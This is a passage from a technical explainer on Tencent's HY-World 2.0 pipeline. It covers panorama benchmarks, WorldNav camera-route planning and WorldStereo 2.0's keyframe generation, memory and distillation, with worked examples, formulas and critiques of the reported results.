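| Aesthetics, flat views | 2.882 | 2.126 | 3.404 | 3.376 |
| Aesthetics, whole image | 4.072 | 3.880 | 4.186 | 4.247 |

The outside models for panoramas from a photograph were CubeDiff, which uses the six faces of a cube, and GenEx.

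| Image to panorama | CubeDiff | GenEx | HY-World 1.0 | HY-Pano 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.828 | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.844 |
| Quality, flat views | 2.938 | 2.917 | 3.317 | 4.026 |
| Quality, whole image | 3.814 | 3.868 | 4.076 | 4.277 |
| Aesthetics, flat views | 2.319 | 2.445 | 2.638 | 3.208 |
| Aesthetics, whole image | 3.645 | 3.646 | 3.767 | 4.056 |

HY-Pano 2.0 scores best on all five measures when it starts from a photograph, and on three of five when it starts from text. Version 1.0 scores best on the other two, and DiT360 also scores higher than HY-Pano 2.0 on the quality of the whole image. Tencent gives no margins of error, so the 0.028 gap in aesthetics may be due to chance.

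The quality of the flat views matters most here because the later stages use views of that kind. HY-Pano 2.0 scored 0.71 higher than version 1.0 on this measure when starting from photographs, but only 0.11 higher when starting from text. The new way of placing the photograph may explain the difference, since a text prompt involves no placement, but the training data and the model also changed. The results have a single column for HY-Pano 2.0, although the *HY-World 2.0* model card lists two versions, with about 80 billion and 425 million parameters.

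None of these scores measures 3D quality. A sharp, well-lit room could score highly on Q-Align even if its walls don't meet properly. CLIP-I measures how closely a panorama resembles the photograph, so a room with the same sofa against every wall might also score well.

Scores that compare generated panoramas with real ones come a little closer. FAED compares whole panoramas using a network trained on panoramas, so it is sensitive to their overall geometry. On a set of indoor scenes, Wu and colleagues' method scored 9.8 on FAED and CubeDiff scored 18.4, where lower is better. In a CLIP-based comparison of flat views from the same test, CubeDiff did better, with 3.2 against 4.6. A model can evidently produce more realistic views with worse overall geometry. Tencent did not report FAED for HY-Pano 2.0.

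### How a mistake in the panorama spreads

If HY-Pano 2.0 draws the ceiling edge from earlier too low by 20 pixels at the point 3.5 metres along the wall, the error is 2.8 degrees, which few people would notice in the picture. But it distorts the shape that the depth model builds from the picture. If the model puts the wall at the right distance, the ceiling sags by about 21 centimetres at that point. If it keeps the ceiling level, the wall moves from 4 metres to almost 4.9 metres away from the camera.

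Every later stage relies on the resulting point cloud, and WorldStereo 2.0 also refers to flat views cut from the panorama. In the final stage, the software adjusts the depth of the new views to agree with the panorama's depth and fits the splats to match its colours. If a later stage drew the ceiling correctly, its output would therefore conflict with everything else, and the process would tend to pull it back towards the mistake.

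Tencent's code saves the panorama as an ordinary image file before the other stages begin, so a user can inspect it first and generate another if the walls look wrong.

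## Planning where the camera should go: WorldNav

A panorama shows only what is visible from its centre, so WorldNav, the second stage of HY-World 2.0, plans up to 35 camera routes to show the rest. Each route starts at the centre and comes with a text instruction for WorldStereo 2.0, the model that generates the views.

For example, a panorama's viewpoint might be in the middle of a courtyard 20 metres square, 1.6 metres above the ground. A car 4.5 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 1.5 metres high stands side-on 4 metres away. It hides its own far side and the paving behind it, all the way to the wall. The hidden area widens with distance, so at the wall, 10 metres from the camera, it is about 11 metres across. The car also hides the lowest 1.4 metres of that part of the wall.

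### Estimating depth in every direction

WorldNav starts by estimating depth with MoGe-2, an existing model that works on ordinary flat images. It therefore cuts the panorama into overlapping flat views and estimates depth in each one separately. The estimates can differ in scale, so the car door might come out at 4 metres and the wall above it at 10 in one view, but at 4.4 and 11 in the next. Joining the two sets of estimates directly would leave a step in the wall.

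MoGe comes with a method for merging such views, which compares ratios of distances. In both views the wall is 2.5 times as far away as the car, so they agree about the shape of the scene. The software takes the logarithm of each distance, which turns ratios into differences. For every pair of neighbouring pixels, it averages the difference over all the views that show both. It then finds the single panoramic depth map that best matches these averages, by minimising

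Σ (x_p − x_q − g_pq)²

where x_p and x_q are the logarithms of the distances at neighbouring pixels p and q, and g_pq is their average difference. Further terms of the same kind compare each pixel with its four neighbours at once. The software solves a small version of the panorama first and uses the answer as a starting point for larger ones.

Tencent raised the number of views from MoGe's default of 12 to 42, and moved the calculation to a graphics processor to keep it fast. MoGe points its 12 views at the corners of an icosahedron, a solid with 20 triangular faces. *360° Depth Estimation from Multiple Fisheye Images with Origami Crown Representation* (2020) illustrates that splitting each face into four gives 42 corners, so Tencent probably chose its views this way. Each of MoGe's views spans 90 degrees horizontally and vertically, which is a sixth of the sphere. Twelve of them cover each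 point twice on average, and 42 would cover it seven times. The extra estimates help average out random errors, but they can't correct a mistake that MoGe-2 makes in every view.

*GeoPano* (Ou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of the disagreement by training a network to estimate the geometry of ten views together. Some of the network's layers exchange information only between patches that face in nearly the same direction. *MoGe-3* (2026) presents a successor to MoGe-2 that has lower errors on most of the paper's tests.

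After merging the depths, WorldNav removes the sky, which has no meaningful distance. It also removes points where depth changes sharply, because a pixel that covers both the edge of a car and the wall behind it can get a depth between the two, which would leave a stray point in mid-air. The remaining points form the panoramic point cloud, which later stages also use.

### Finding objects and walkable ground

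From the merged depth map, WorldNav also builds the coarse mesh for its collision checks, using HY-World 1.0's method.

To find objects worth a closer look, Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model from Alibaba, names the main landmarks and obstacles in the panorama. SAM3, a segmentation model from Meta, outlines them. The software combines each outline with the depth map to find the object's position in 3D. It discards points too far from the rest, because an outline often includes a little of the background. If 5 per cent of a car's points were on a wall 6 metres behind it, they would shift the car's estimated centre by 30 centimetres.

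Recast Navigation, an open-source library for games, then works out where a character could move and produces a navigation mesh. *HY-World 2.0* lists three corrections to this mesh:

- The software casts rays to find the ground and moves misplaced corners of the mesh onto it.
- It trims the edges, so that the camera keeps some distance from obstacles.
- It adds polygons to bridge areas that are not connected.

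The bridges are useful where the panorama is missing a strip of ground, but they could also join two areas separated by a real barrier, such as a hedge.

### Checking for collisions and finding a way round

Ray-casting sends an imaginary straight line from the camera and finds the first polygon it hits. For a ray that starts at o and travels in direction d, and a polygon in the plane n · x = c, the distance to the plane is

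s = (c − n · o) / (n · d)

if d has length 1. The software also has to check that the hit lies inside the polygon. In the courtyard, a ray towards the car hits it after 4 metres, so the camera can move 3 metres that way but not 5.

When the camera has to get around an obstacle, WorldNav uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest paths between connected points. The algorithm gives the starting point a distance of zero. It then repeatedly picks the unvisited point nearest the start and checks whether going through that point shortens the route to any of its neighbours.

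Suppose there is a flower bed on the other side of the courtyard, 2 metres from the camera. It is 40 centimetres high and 1 metre deep, and extends 1 metre to the left of the camera and 3 metres to the right. The camera looks over the top, so the panorama shows the ground beyond it. To reach a spot 6 metres straight ahead while staying half a metre clear of the bed, the camera would travel about 7 metres round the left end or 10 metres round the right, so the algorithm picks the left. Low obstacles like this cause most of the detours, because the ground behind a tall obstacle is usually missing from the map.

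### The five kinds of route

| Route | Maximum | What it is meant to add |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 9 | Wider and higher views of the whole scene |
| Surrounding | 5 | The sides and backs of important objects |
| Reconstruction-aware | 10 | Surfaces missing from the coarse mesh |
| Wandering | 3 | Closer views of distant areas |
| Aerial | 8 | Views from above |

For **regular routes**, which don't depend on any object, WorldNav divides the panorama into three 120-degree views and places a target in the middle of each, at the view's median depth. The camera circles 45 degrees upwards around the target, and also swings 120 degrees to either side. A further 60-degree swing from the raised position gives another view from above. WorldNav puts the upward movement first because it provides an overview, which helps the generator keep the background consistent. It discards any route that collisions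 shorten to almost nothing.

If the target in the car's direction is 6 metres away at eye level, the upward movement takes the camera to 5.8 metres above the ground. From there the car hides 1.4 metres of the paving behind it, compared with 4.2 metres from the centre of the courtyard, but the car's far doors are still out of sight.

**Surrounding routes** circle the object, at a greater distance for larger objects so that they fit in the view. WorldNav tests 72 points around the circle, one every 5 degrees. If the circle is 4 metres from the centre of the car, the points are 35 centimetres apart. WorldNav joins the usable points into an arc, trims any end that strays from the circle, and finds the shortest path from the centre of the courtyard to the nearer end. The arc may be incomplete because the panorama doesn't show the ground on the far side of the car, and the navigation mesh may have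 a hole there. The camera would still get a good view of the car's front and rear.

**Reconstruction-aware routes** start from a side effect of the coarse mesh, which connects neighbouring pixels even when one shows the car's bumper and the next shows the wall far behind it. At one grid point per half degree, the polygon between them would be about 6 metres long and less than 9 centimetres wide. No real surface looks like that, so a very elongated polygon usually marks the edge of something the panorama doesn't show. The threshold for elongation can't be too low, because paving 10 metres away, seen at a shallow angle, also produces polygons about seven times as long as they are wide.

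WorldNav groups the elongated polygons, picks a representative point for each group and assigns that point to the nearest landmark. It then looks for a position from which the camera would face the gap at the right vertical angle. If several positions qualify, it picks the one with the longest view across the navigation mesh. From there, the camera circles the gap while facing it. In the courtyard, these routes would start near the two bumpers and are meant to show the far doors and the hidden paving.

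**Wandering routes** go as far as possible from the centre. WorldNav divides the navigation mesh into eight sectors, finds the farthest reachable point in each by walking distance, and keeps at most three routes. If a passage leads out of the courtyard, one route could follow it to the end of the visible ground. These routes also bring the camera closer to the walls. In a panorama 2,560 pixels wide, one pixel covers about 2.5 centimetres of a wall 10 metres away, which is too coarse to show the joints between bricks.

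**Aerial routes** repeat the surrounding and wandering routes with the camera angle raised by 45 degrees, or less where the view would run into the mesh. There are at most eight, based on five surrounding routes and three wandering ones. Around the car, they would also show the roof and more of the ground on the far side.

Few scenes will get all 35 routes, because the number of surrounding and reconstruction-aware routes depends on how many objects WorldNav finds. Each object probably gets one surrounding route and two reconstruction-aware routes, since the limits are five and ten. If WorldNav found only the car and the flower bed, the courtyard would then get at most 23 routes: nine regular, two surrounding, four reconstruction-aware, three wandering and five aerial.

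### Tencent tested the routes with pictures

The evidence for WorldNav is a visual comparison without scores. Tencent fitted splats to the panorama alone, then added the views from each kind of route in turn. The panorama alone left large holes. Regular routes removed most of them, but the sides and backs of a car, a cabin and an arcade machine were still incomplete. Surrounding and reconstruction-aware routes filled these in. Wandering routes sharpened distant walls and floors, and aerial routes made the scene look better from above.

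The pictures are good evidence that a panorama isn't enough and that extra views help, but weaker evidence for these particular routes, because every step also added more images. A fairer test would compare WorldNav's images with the same number from random collision-free routes. Tencent also added the surrounding and reconstruction-aware routes together, so the pictures don't show whether both are necessary. Tencent could have measured how much of each surface the routes reveal by using game-engine scenes, where the complete geometry is known.

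### Where fixed rules can fail

WorldNav uses neural networks to interpret the panorama, but it plans routes using rules that Tencent wrote by hand. The rules are predictable and need no training data, and planning takes only about three minutes. But the routes can only be as good as the map, and WorldNav plans them before the system generates any new views. The *HY-World 2.0* model card lists planning as a separate program that runs first. WorldNav therefore can't plan around objects that WorldStereo 2.0 adds later, such as a trailer behind the car.

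Other systems choose routes more flexibly. *ABot-3DWorld 0* (2026) describes a planner that also uses MoGe-2, Recast, Qwen3-VL and SAM3. It generates many candidate routes, then selects for coverage, good views of objects and enough overlap between images for reconstruction. It also removes routes that are too similar. *Valerant* (Qiao, Wang and Ma, 2026) describes a system that plans the route as the world grows. At each step, the system generates a video for each of five possible moves, reconstructs the geometry, and keeps the collision-free move with the best combined score for new coverage and forward progress. This lets it adapt the route to what the video model adds, but it has to generate five videos for every one it keeps. These comparisons don't show which approach produces better scenes, because the systems also use different generators.

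Depth errors are probably the most serious risk for WorldNav. If MoGe-2's depth map shows a large mirror as an opening, the navigation mesh may continue into the reflected room, and a wandering route may go straight through the glass. The collision check won't catch this because it uses a mesh built from the same depth map.

Missing a landmark does less damage. If Qwen3-VL overlooks the car, WorldNav plans no surrounding route for it. WorldNav can still detect the stretched polygons behind the car, but will assign them to another landmark, such as the flower bed, and may choose a poor viewpoint. Regular and wandering routes would still pass through the courtyard.

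Closed rooms leave little space for any of these movements. In a living room with a ceiling 1.2 metres above the camera, circling 45 degrees upwards around a target 2.5 metres away would require the camera to rise almost 1.8 metres. It would reach the ceiling at 29 degrees. If the door is shut, wandering routes are also confined to the room. *ABot-3DWorld 0* uses small changes of viewpoint as a fallback when the navigation mesh is too small for a route. Tencent describes no equivalent.

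*PanoTrek* (2026), a paper on route planning inside 3D models of homes, notes that a platform outside the building can look like free floor and even appear in the list of rooms. Its planner therefore decides which areas are indoors before it searches for a path, and checks the clearance at walls and door frames. WorldNav's bridges make this mistake more likely because they could connect a room to a balcony through the wall between them.

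## Generating new views along the routes: WorldStereo 2.0

WorldStereo 2.0 generates the images a camera would capture along WorldNav's routes. Tencent adapted this diffusion model from a pretrained video generator, and the *HY-World 2.0* model card lists its size as about 17 billion parameters. In the courtyard from the previous section, the model has to invent the far side of the car, the paving behind it and the bottom of the wall. Several routes may pass behind the car, so its far doors have to look the same in every set of images.

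Tencent trained the model in three stages: following a camera route, keeping new views consistent with earlier ones, and working in fewer denoising steps.

### Why Tencent replaced video with keyframes

A typical video generator compresses time as well as space. It encodes the first frame on its own and the later frames in groups, with one latent per group. With four frames to a group, 81 frames become 1 + 80 ÷ 4 = 21 latents. Zhang and colleagues used these settings in WorldStereo 1.0.

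Grouping works well when little changes between frames. If the camera turns 120 degrees across the courtyard in 81 frames, it turns about 1.5 degrees per frame. With the sample camera from the first section, the end of the car then moves about 14 pixels per frame near the middle of the image, and 41 pixels between the first and last frames of a group. A latent cell covers only 8×8 pixels, so within one group the same cell might have to represent a door, a bumper and the wall. The decoder can't fully separate them, which causes motion blur and bent shapes. At a fifteenth of that speed, the four frames would be nearly identical and compress well, but they would add almost nothing to a 3D reconstruction.

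WorldStereo 2.0 encodes each image separately. The same 21 latents then hold 21 sharp keyframes, 6 degrees apart, which cover the same 120 degrees. Neighbouring keyframes still share about 90 per cent of their view. The frames are sharper, but generation is no faster because the diffusion model processes as many tokens as before. The output also loses the smooth motion between keyframes, which reconstruction doesn't need.

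Tencent calls the encoder and decoder Keyframe-VAE, after the variational autoencoder (VAE), the usual kind of network for making latents. Tencent could reuse an existing design because most video encoders already treat the first frame as a single image. They preserve that frame well because a model that animates a photograph has to start from an accurate copy. Keyframe-VAE treats every keyframe this way. The keyframes don't depend on each other at this step, so several processors can encode and decode them at once.

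### Following the route

In the first training stage, the model learns to produce the view from a requested camera position. It gets two kinds of guidance.

One is a picture made from a point cloud. The software lifts the pixels of a reference image into 3D with the formula from the first section, P = R · (D · K⁻¹ · x) + t, and projects the points into each new view:

x′ ∼ Kᵢ · Rᵢ⁻¹ · (P − tᵢ)

Here Kᵢ, Rᵢ and tᵢ are the intrinsics, rotation and position of the new camera, and ∼ means that dividing the result by its third coordinate gives the pixel. *HY-World 2.0* prints only the lifting step and labels the camera matrices in it as belonging to the new view. This is probably a notation error, because the pixel and its depth come from the reference image. Zhang and colleagues give nearly the same formula without that label.

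Suppose the reference camera stands in the middle of the courtyard and faces the car. The car's right-hand end is 2.25 metres to the right and 4 metres ahead, and appears at column 615 of the image. A new camera stands 3 metres to the right of the first and 2 metres further forward, turned 45 degrees to the left. In its image, the same point appears at column 559. The area just to the right of that point should show the end of the car, but the reference image contains neither that surface nor the paving and low wall behind it. This leaves a hole in the new image, which the diffusion model has to fill.

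The other kind of guidance uses Plücker coordinates, six numbers that describe the ray of light through each pixel. Three give the ray's direction d, and the other three are the cross product o × d, where o is the camera's position. Together they identify one straight line through the scene. Every pixel has a ray, including those in the hole, so the model gets information about the camera even where it has no points.

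A small network, which Tencent calls an adapter, processes this guidance and passes the result to the main network. Tencent kept the main network frozen at this stage in WorldStereo 1.0, but also retrained part of it in version 2.0 because that network had originally learned to work with latents of grouped frames.

### Measuring camera control

Camera control matters because the final stage uses the planned camera positions to place the keyframes in 3D. If a keyframe shows the view from 10 centimetres left of its planned position, its surfaces end up in the wrong place.

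To test this, researchers generate images along a known route and use a reconstruction model to estimate where the camera was in each one. Zhang and colleagues used WorldMirror for this. Three errors compare the estimated route with the requested one:

- Rotation error is the angle between the two camera orientations, arccos((tr(RᵀR̂) − 1) / 2), where R is the requested rotation, R̂ is the estimated one and tr adds up the diagonal of the matrix.
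- Translation error is the distance between the two camera positions.
- Absolute trajectory error usually lines up the two complete paths first, then measures how far apart they still are.

Tencent tested the camera-control version of WorldStereo 2.0, without memory, on 100 images from outside its training data. Lower is better for the errors, and higher is better for Q-Align, the image rating from the panorama section. SEVA is a model that generates new views from camera positions.

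| Model | Rotation error | Translation error | Trajectory error | Q-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 1.690 | 1.578 | 2.879 | 3.232 |
| Gen3C | 0.944 | 1.580 | 2.789 | 3.353 |
| WorldPlay | 3.481 | 1.288 | 2.722 | 3.628 |
| WorldCompass | 3.452 | 1.068 | 2.379 | 3.615 |
| WorldStereo 1.0 | 0.762 | 1.245 | 2.141 | 4.149 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 0.492 | 0.968 | 1.768 | 4.205 |

The rotation error fell by 35 per cent from version 1.0 to 2.0, and the other two errors by about 20 per cent. WorldPlay and WorldCompass were trained to follow key presses, so they probably follow complicated camera routes poorly. WorldStereo 2.0 also scores best on three of the four image-quality measures that Tencent reports. WorldPlay scores slightly higher on the fourth, CLIP-IQA+, with 0.552 against 0.544.

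The errors are most useful for comparing models within this test. *PanoTrek* gives rotation error in radians, but these scores can't be average angles in radians, because WorldPlay's 3.481 exceeds π, the largest possible angle between two orientations. They may be in degrees or be sums over several frames. The routes also differ between papers. In Zhang and colleagues' test, which also used 100 images, WorldStereo 1.0 had a rotation error of 0.132 without memory, so the new routes are probably much harder.

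### How much the keyframes helped

Tencent then compared ways of training the main network on the same 100 images. Besides self-attention, the network contains cross-attention layers, which bring in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Participants in a user study rated camera control and image quality.

| Latents | Frozen parts of the main network | Rotation error | Trajectory error | Q-Align | Users, camera | Users, quality |
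|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | All | 0.762 | 2.141 | 4.149 | 84.85% | 46.46% |
| Keyframe | All | 0.768 | 2.027 | 4.060 | – | – |
| Keyframe | None | 0.578 | 2.245 | 4.237 | 93.81% | 60.61% |
| Keyframe | Cross-attention | 0.684 | 2.111 | 4.181 | 93.13% | 60.95% |
| Keyframe | Cross-attention and feed-forward | 0.492 | 1.768 | 4.205 | 92.44% | 64.39% |

Switching to keyframes without retraining the main network barely changed the rotation error and slightly lowered the image rating. Retraining the whole network gave the sharpest images according to Q-Align, but the network overfitted, and the images drifted in style along the route. Tencent chose the last version, which had the lowest camera errors and the highest user score for quality.

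The user score for quality rose from 46.46 to 64.39 per cent, but keyframes may not account for the whole increase, because the version with video latents kept its main network frozen while the best keyframe version had extra training. Tencent would need to retrain the same layers with video latents to separate the two effects. The percentages add up to far more than 100, so they aren't shares of a single vote. Tencent doesn't say how many people took part.

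### A memory for shape

The second training stage adds two kinds of memory. Global-geometric memory keeps the scene's overall shape consistent by giving the model a point cloud of the whole scene, not just the part visible in one reference image.

After the first stage, the model follows the supplied points only loosely. This is useful when the depth estimates are poor, but the model also ignores most of the geometry when the points are accurate, so supplying more points isn't enough. Tencent therefore trained it further on point clouds that include points from other views along the route. These extra points often show what belongs in the new image, so the model learns to rely on them more.

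To generate a world, HY-World 2.0 uses the panoramic point cloud from WorldNav. A separate program renders these points along all the routes before WorldStereo 2.0 starts. In version 1.0, each finished video added points to the cloud. The new arrangement is simpler, and an error in one generated view can't distort the guide for the next. But the cloud has no points on the far side of the car, so global-geometric memory can't keep the far doors consistent between routes.

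### A memory for detail

Spatial-stereo memory handles this by giving the model earlier images as references. The memory starts with flat views cut from the panorama (version 1.0 used 27) and grows as the model adds finished keyframes. For a new route, the software retrieves the stored images whose fields of view overlap most in 3D with those of the new keyframes. It places each retrieved image to the right of the corresponding keyframe, so the model processes a double-width picture.

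The network also needs to know which images belong together. It uses rotary position embedding, which turns each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, the attention calculation becomes

(R(mω) · q) · (R(nω) · k) = q · R((n − m)ω) · k

where R is a rotation and ω is a fixed rate. Only the difference n − m matters. Each token has a position in time as well as a row and a column.

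WorldStereo 2.0 gives a retrieved image the same time position as its keyframe and continues the keyframe's column numbering. For example, if keyframe 12 has a latent 80 cells wide, its columns are numbered 1 to 80, the retrieved image's columns are numbered 81 to 160, and both have time position 12. Adding the retrieved images to the end of the sequence instead might give this one time position 22 and another 23, as if the camera had reached those places after the end of the route.

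Tencent also tested joining the images along the time dimension instead of side by side. The trajectory error rose from 0.048 to 0.114, and the new images matched the real views less closely. This is good evidence for the side-by-side arrangement, because the rest of the training recipe stayed the same.

In *WorldBridge*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead give images from outside the camera's route no time position, and relate them to the new views only through their camera positions. For these images, their model's error in reproducing the reference was 0.344, compared with 0.391 when they trained it with a fixed time position for every such image. This result doesn't count against Tencent's method, which chooses the time position to match a particular keyframe.

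WorldStereo 2.0 also changes the memory in several other ways:

- It processes the retrieved images in the main network, where version 1.0 had a separate branch.
- It retrieves images only for the keyframes where they are most useful, which saves computation and memory.
- Every keyframe can draw on every retrieved image. In version 1.0, each frame could use only its own partner.
- Seven numbers describe each camera, four for its rotation and three for its position. They replace the maps that gave version 1.0 the 3D position of every pixel.

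With the last change, the model no longer gets an explicit list of matching points and has to find the matches itself. But it can now train on images without carefully aligned depth maps.

As in WorldPlay, retrieval can fail when something blocks the view. An image from the middle of the courtyard may overlap with a new view from beside the far wall, but it gives little information about the car's far doors.

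Qiao and colleagues compared HY-World 2.0's worlds with their own and saw weaker consistency between views in HY-World 2.0's. They suggest that errors in the panorama spread or grow when WorldStereo 2.0 fills in the missing areas. Their evidence for this is a visual comparison, which can't separate the panorama's errors from those of the later stages.

### Training on damaged data

To train the detail memory, Tencent needed pairs of camera routes through the same scene. Real-world datasets rarely include these, so Tencent took two stretches of the same video that shared 30 to 90 per cent of their duration, and used one as the target and the other as the memory. Some remembered frames therefore lay beyond the ends of the target route, and the model couldn't succeed just by interpolating between remembered frames. Tencent also rendered scenes in Unreal Engine with several camera routes through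 each one, which is closer to how WorldStereo 2.0 works in practice.

Clean training data would make the model trust its memories too much. The point clouds it gets in use have errors, and the stored keyframes are themselves generated. Tencent therefore damaged the training data on purpose:

- It shrank half of the depth maps with an interpolation method that averages neighbouring pixels, which leaves stray points at the edges of objects.
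- It blurred 10 per cent of the depth maps slightly, which creates floaters.
- For half of the samples from real scenes, it kept the raw estimated depth with all its noise.
- It added motion blur and colour changes to some retrieved images, and cropped images at random so that the overlap between views varied.

Stronger damage to the point clouds backfired. The model stopped trusting them, and the geometry no longer matched between routes.

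*PanoTrek* describes a more direct way to deal with unreliable geometry. Its software calculates a confidence value for every projected pixel. The value is low where the projection stretches the texture and near the edges of objects, and zero where there is no data. The generator receives a map of these values along with the picture, whereas WorldStereo 2.0 has to infer from the picture alone which points are reliable.

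### Measuring the effect of memory

To measure memory, researchers compare a generated image with the real image from the same camera position. They use three scores.

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, compares the images pixel by pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and MSE is the average squared difference, then

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(1 / MSE)

The unit is the decibel, and higher is better. A typical difference of 0.1 gives 20 decibels.

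SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small patches. Leaving out two small constants that prevent division by zero, it is

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ · 2σₓᵧ) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ²) · (σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where μ is a patch's average brightness, σ² its variance, and σₓᵧ the covariance, which measures how far the two patches vary together. Identical patches score 1. If one patch has an average brightness of 0.5 and the other is the same but brighter by 0.1 everywhere, SSIM is still 0.98, although PSNR is only 20 decibels.

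LPIPS, or learned perceptual image patch similarity, passes both images through a neural network and compares the network's internal responses to each. A lower score means the images are more similar. LPIPS helps detect blur, because a blurred image can have roughly the right colour at every pixel and still look wrong.

Tencent added the parts of its training recipe one at a time. Each row below includes everything above it.

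| Training recipe | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | Rotation error | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera control only | 16.13 | 0.474 | 0.349 | 0.396 | 0.071 |
| Both memories | 20.94 | 0.640 | 0.170 | 0.407 | 0.046 |
| Trainable feed-forward layers | 21.56 | 0.667 | 0.162 | 0.351 | 0.035 |
| Damaged point clouds | 21.36 | 0.632 | 0.163 | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| Damaged retrieved images | 20.86 | 0.639 | 0.165 | 0.322 | 0.067 |
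| Seven camera numbers | 21.06 | 0.639 | 0.164 | 0.329 | 0.048 |
| Twice as many samples per training step | 21.63 | 0.669 | 0.156 | 0.296 | 0.041 |
| Distillation | 21.84 | 0.669 | 0.165 | 0.316 | 0.072 |

The memories made by far the largest difference. PSNR rose from 16.13 to 20.94 decibels, so the typical pixel error fell from about 16 to 9 per cent of the full brightness range. LPIPS halved. A model without memory can't use what the other images show, so a large gain is expected if the memory works. The scores don't measure how well the model generates surfaces that appear in none of the images.

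Tencent added both memories at once, but Zhang and colleagues added them one at a time when testing version 1.0 on 100 scenes with real or rendered reference views. Global-geometric memory, which uses the point cloud, raised PSNR from 14.64 to 17.45 decibels, and adding spatial-stereo memory raised it to 18.40. Spatial-stereo memory improved this score less, but it is better at preserving fine detail.

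Over the two steps of damaging the training data, PSNR on clean data fell by 0.7 decibels and the trajectory error almost doubled, from 0.035 to 0.067. *HY-World 2.0* describes this gap as small and the damage as "crucial for overall robustness". The robustness claim is plausible, but Tencent gives no scores for tests with faulty point clouds or generated reference images, where the benefit should appear.

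### Distillation to four steps

The third stage trains a student model that needs only four denoising steps. In version 1.0, the same approach cut the steps from 40 to four, which made generation ten times faster. Dropping classifier-free guidance, which runs the network twice at each step to strengthen the prompt's influence, doubled that speed.

Tencent uses distribution matching distillation, which doesn't require the student to copy individual images. It compares the range of images that the student produces with the range that the teacher would produce. The gradient, which determines how to change the student's weights θ, is essentially

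∇L = −E[(s_real(xₜ, t) − s_fake(xₜ, t)) · dxₜ/dθ]

The student generates a set of keyframes, and the software adds noise to get xₜ, where t is the amount of noise. Two other networks then each calculate a score, the direction of change that would make the noisy images more probable as output from the teacher (s_real) or from the current student (s_fake). The last factor converts the difference between the scores into changes in the student's weights, and E averages over many examples.

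Suppose the student makes nearly every car silver, while the teacher makes cars of many colours. Then s_fake points strongly towards silver and s_real less so. The difference between them pushes the student away from silver. When the student and teacher produce the same range of images, the two scores cancel and training stops changing the student.

All three networks start as copies of the model from the second stage. The one that calculates s_real stays frozen. The one that calculates s_fake must track the student as it changes, so Tencent updates it five times for every student update.

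For version 1.0, Zhang and colleagues distilled only the camera-controlled model and attached the memory afterwards, because they had too little memory training data with well-aligned depth. Version 2.0's detail memory doesn't need well-aligned depth, and Tencent had more rendered scenes, so Tencent distilled the model with the memory already attached. It reports that this improved camera control and memory.

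Even so, distillation raised the trajectory error from 0.041 to 0.072, about the same as the error without any memory, and the translation error from 0.036 to 0.052. PSNR improved slightly and LPIPS got slightly worse. Tencent describes camera control after distillation as comparable, which is fair for rotation but overstates the accuracy of position.

### Scenes reconstructed from one image

Tencent also tested whether the generated views produce accurate geometry. Each model received one photograph of a real scene from Tanks and Temples or MipNeRF360, two collections with many photographs of each scene. Tencent then compared the points from each model's views with a point cloud made from the other photographs. It chose harder routes than in the tests of version 1.0, including complete loops around objects.

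Precision is the percentage of generated points that lie close to a reference point. Recall is the percentage of reference points that have a generated point close by. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. Lyra and FlashWorld, the two additional models in this test, generate splats directly.

| Model | Tanks and Temples: precision | Recall | F1 | MipNeRF360: precision | Recall | F1 |
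|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 33.59 | 35.34 | 36.73 | 22.38 | 55.63 | 28.75 |
| Gen3C | 46.73 | 25.51 | 31.24 | 23.28 | 75.37 | 35.26 |
| Lyra | 50.38 | 28.67 | 32.54 | 30.02 | 58.60 | 36.05 |
| FlashWorld | 26.58 | 20.72 | 22.29 | 35.97 | 53.77 | 42.60 |
| WorldStereo 2.0 | 43.62 | 41.02 | 41.43 | 43.19 | 65.32 | 51.27 |
| WorldStereo 2.0, distilled | 40.41 | 44.41 | 43.16 | 42.34 | 64.83 | 50.52 |

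The two versions of WorldStereo 2.0 have the highest F1 scores on both collections because their precision and recall are both reasonably good. Lyra has the best precision on Tanks and Temples but covers less than a third of the reference points. Gen3C has the best recall on MipNeRF360, but over three quarters of its points are in the wrong place. WorldStereo 2.0 also has the highest AUC, which summarises the results over many definitions of "close".

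Two of the F1 scores for Tanks and Temples are impossible. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it can't exceed their ordinary average. That average is 34.5 for SEVA and 42.4 for the distilled WorldStereo 2.0, but the table gives F1 scores of 36.73 and 43.16. The limit applies to each scene, so it also applies to scores averaged over several scenes. At least one number in each of the two rows must be wrong, and the model card repeats them. If the precision and recall are correct, SEVA is still well behind, but the distilled model's lead over the undistilled one is in doubt.

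The test doesn't include WorldStereo 1.0, so it doesn't directly measure how much the reconstruction improved between versions. The F1 scores from the earlier tests aren't comparable because those tests used easier routes.

### Generating several panoramas together

WorldStereo 2.0 builds up its memory as it generates views, so the order of the routes can matter. The first route to pass behind the car determines what the far doors look like, and later routes have to match that appearance even if they offer a better view of the doors.

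*WorldExpand* (Yin, Cao and colleagues, 2026), by several of the people who worked on WorldStereo, avoids this by generating four new panoramas at the same time. Yin and colleagues argue that covering a scene with ordinary views takes many overlapping images, while a panorama shows everything around one point. Their software tests camera positions around the original viewpoint and counts the pixels in each view that the existing point cloud doesn't cover. It then picks the position with the highest count in each of four directions. To save time and memory, the panoramas exchange information in only some of the model's layers. The researchers tested the layers one by one, cut the connection in the 30 where this did the least harm, then trained the model further, which kept the quality about the same.

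They feed the results into the same reconstruction process as HY-World 2.0. Their method ran up to 8.6 times faster than Matrix-3D, which generates panoramic video, and gave better reconstructions. They didn't compare it with WorldStereo 2.0. Four panoramas are probably enough for a simple room, but a courtyard with several large objects may still need routes that circle each one.

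## Recovering 3D geometry from photos and video: WorldMirror 2.0

WorldStereo 2.0's keyframes are flat images, so HY-World 2.0 uses WorldMirror 2.0 to estimate how far away everything in them is. WorldMirror 2.0 can also be used on its own to reconstruct real places in 3D from photos or video.

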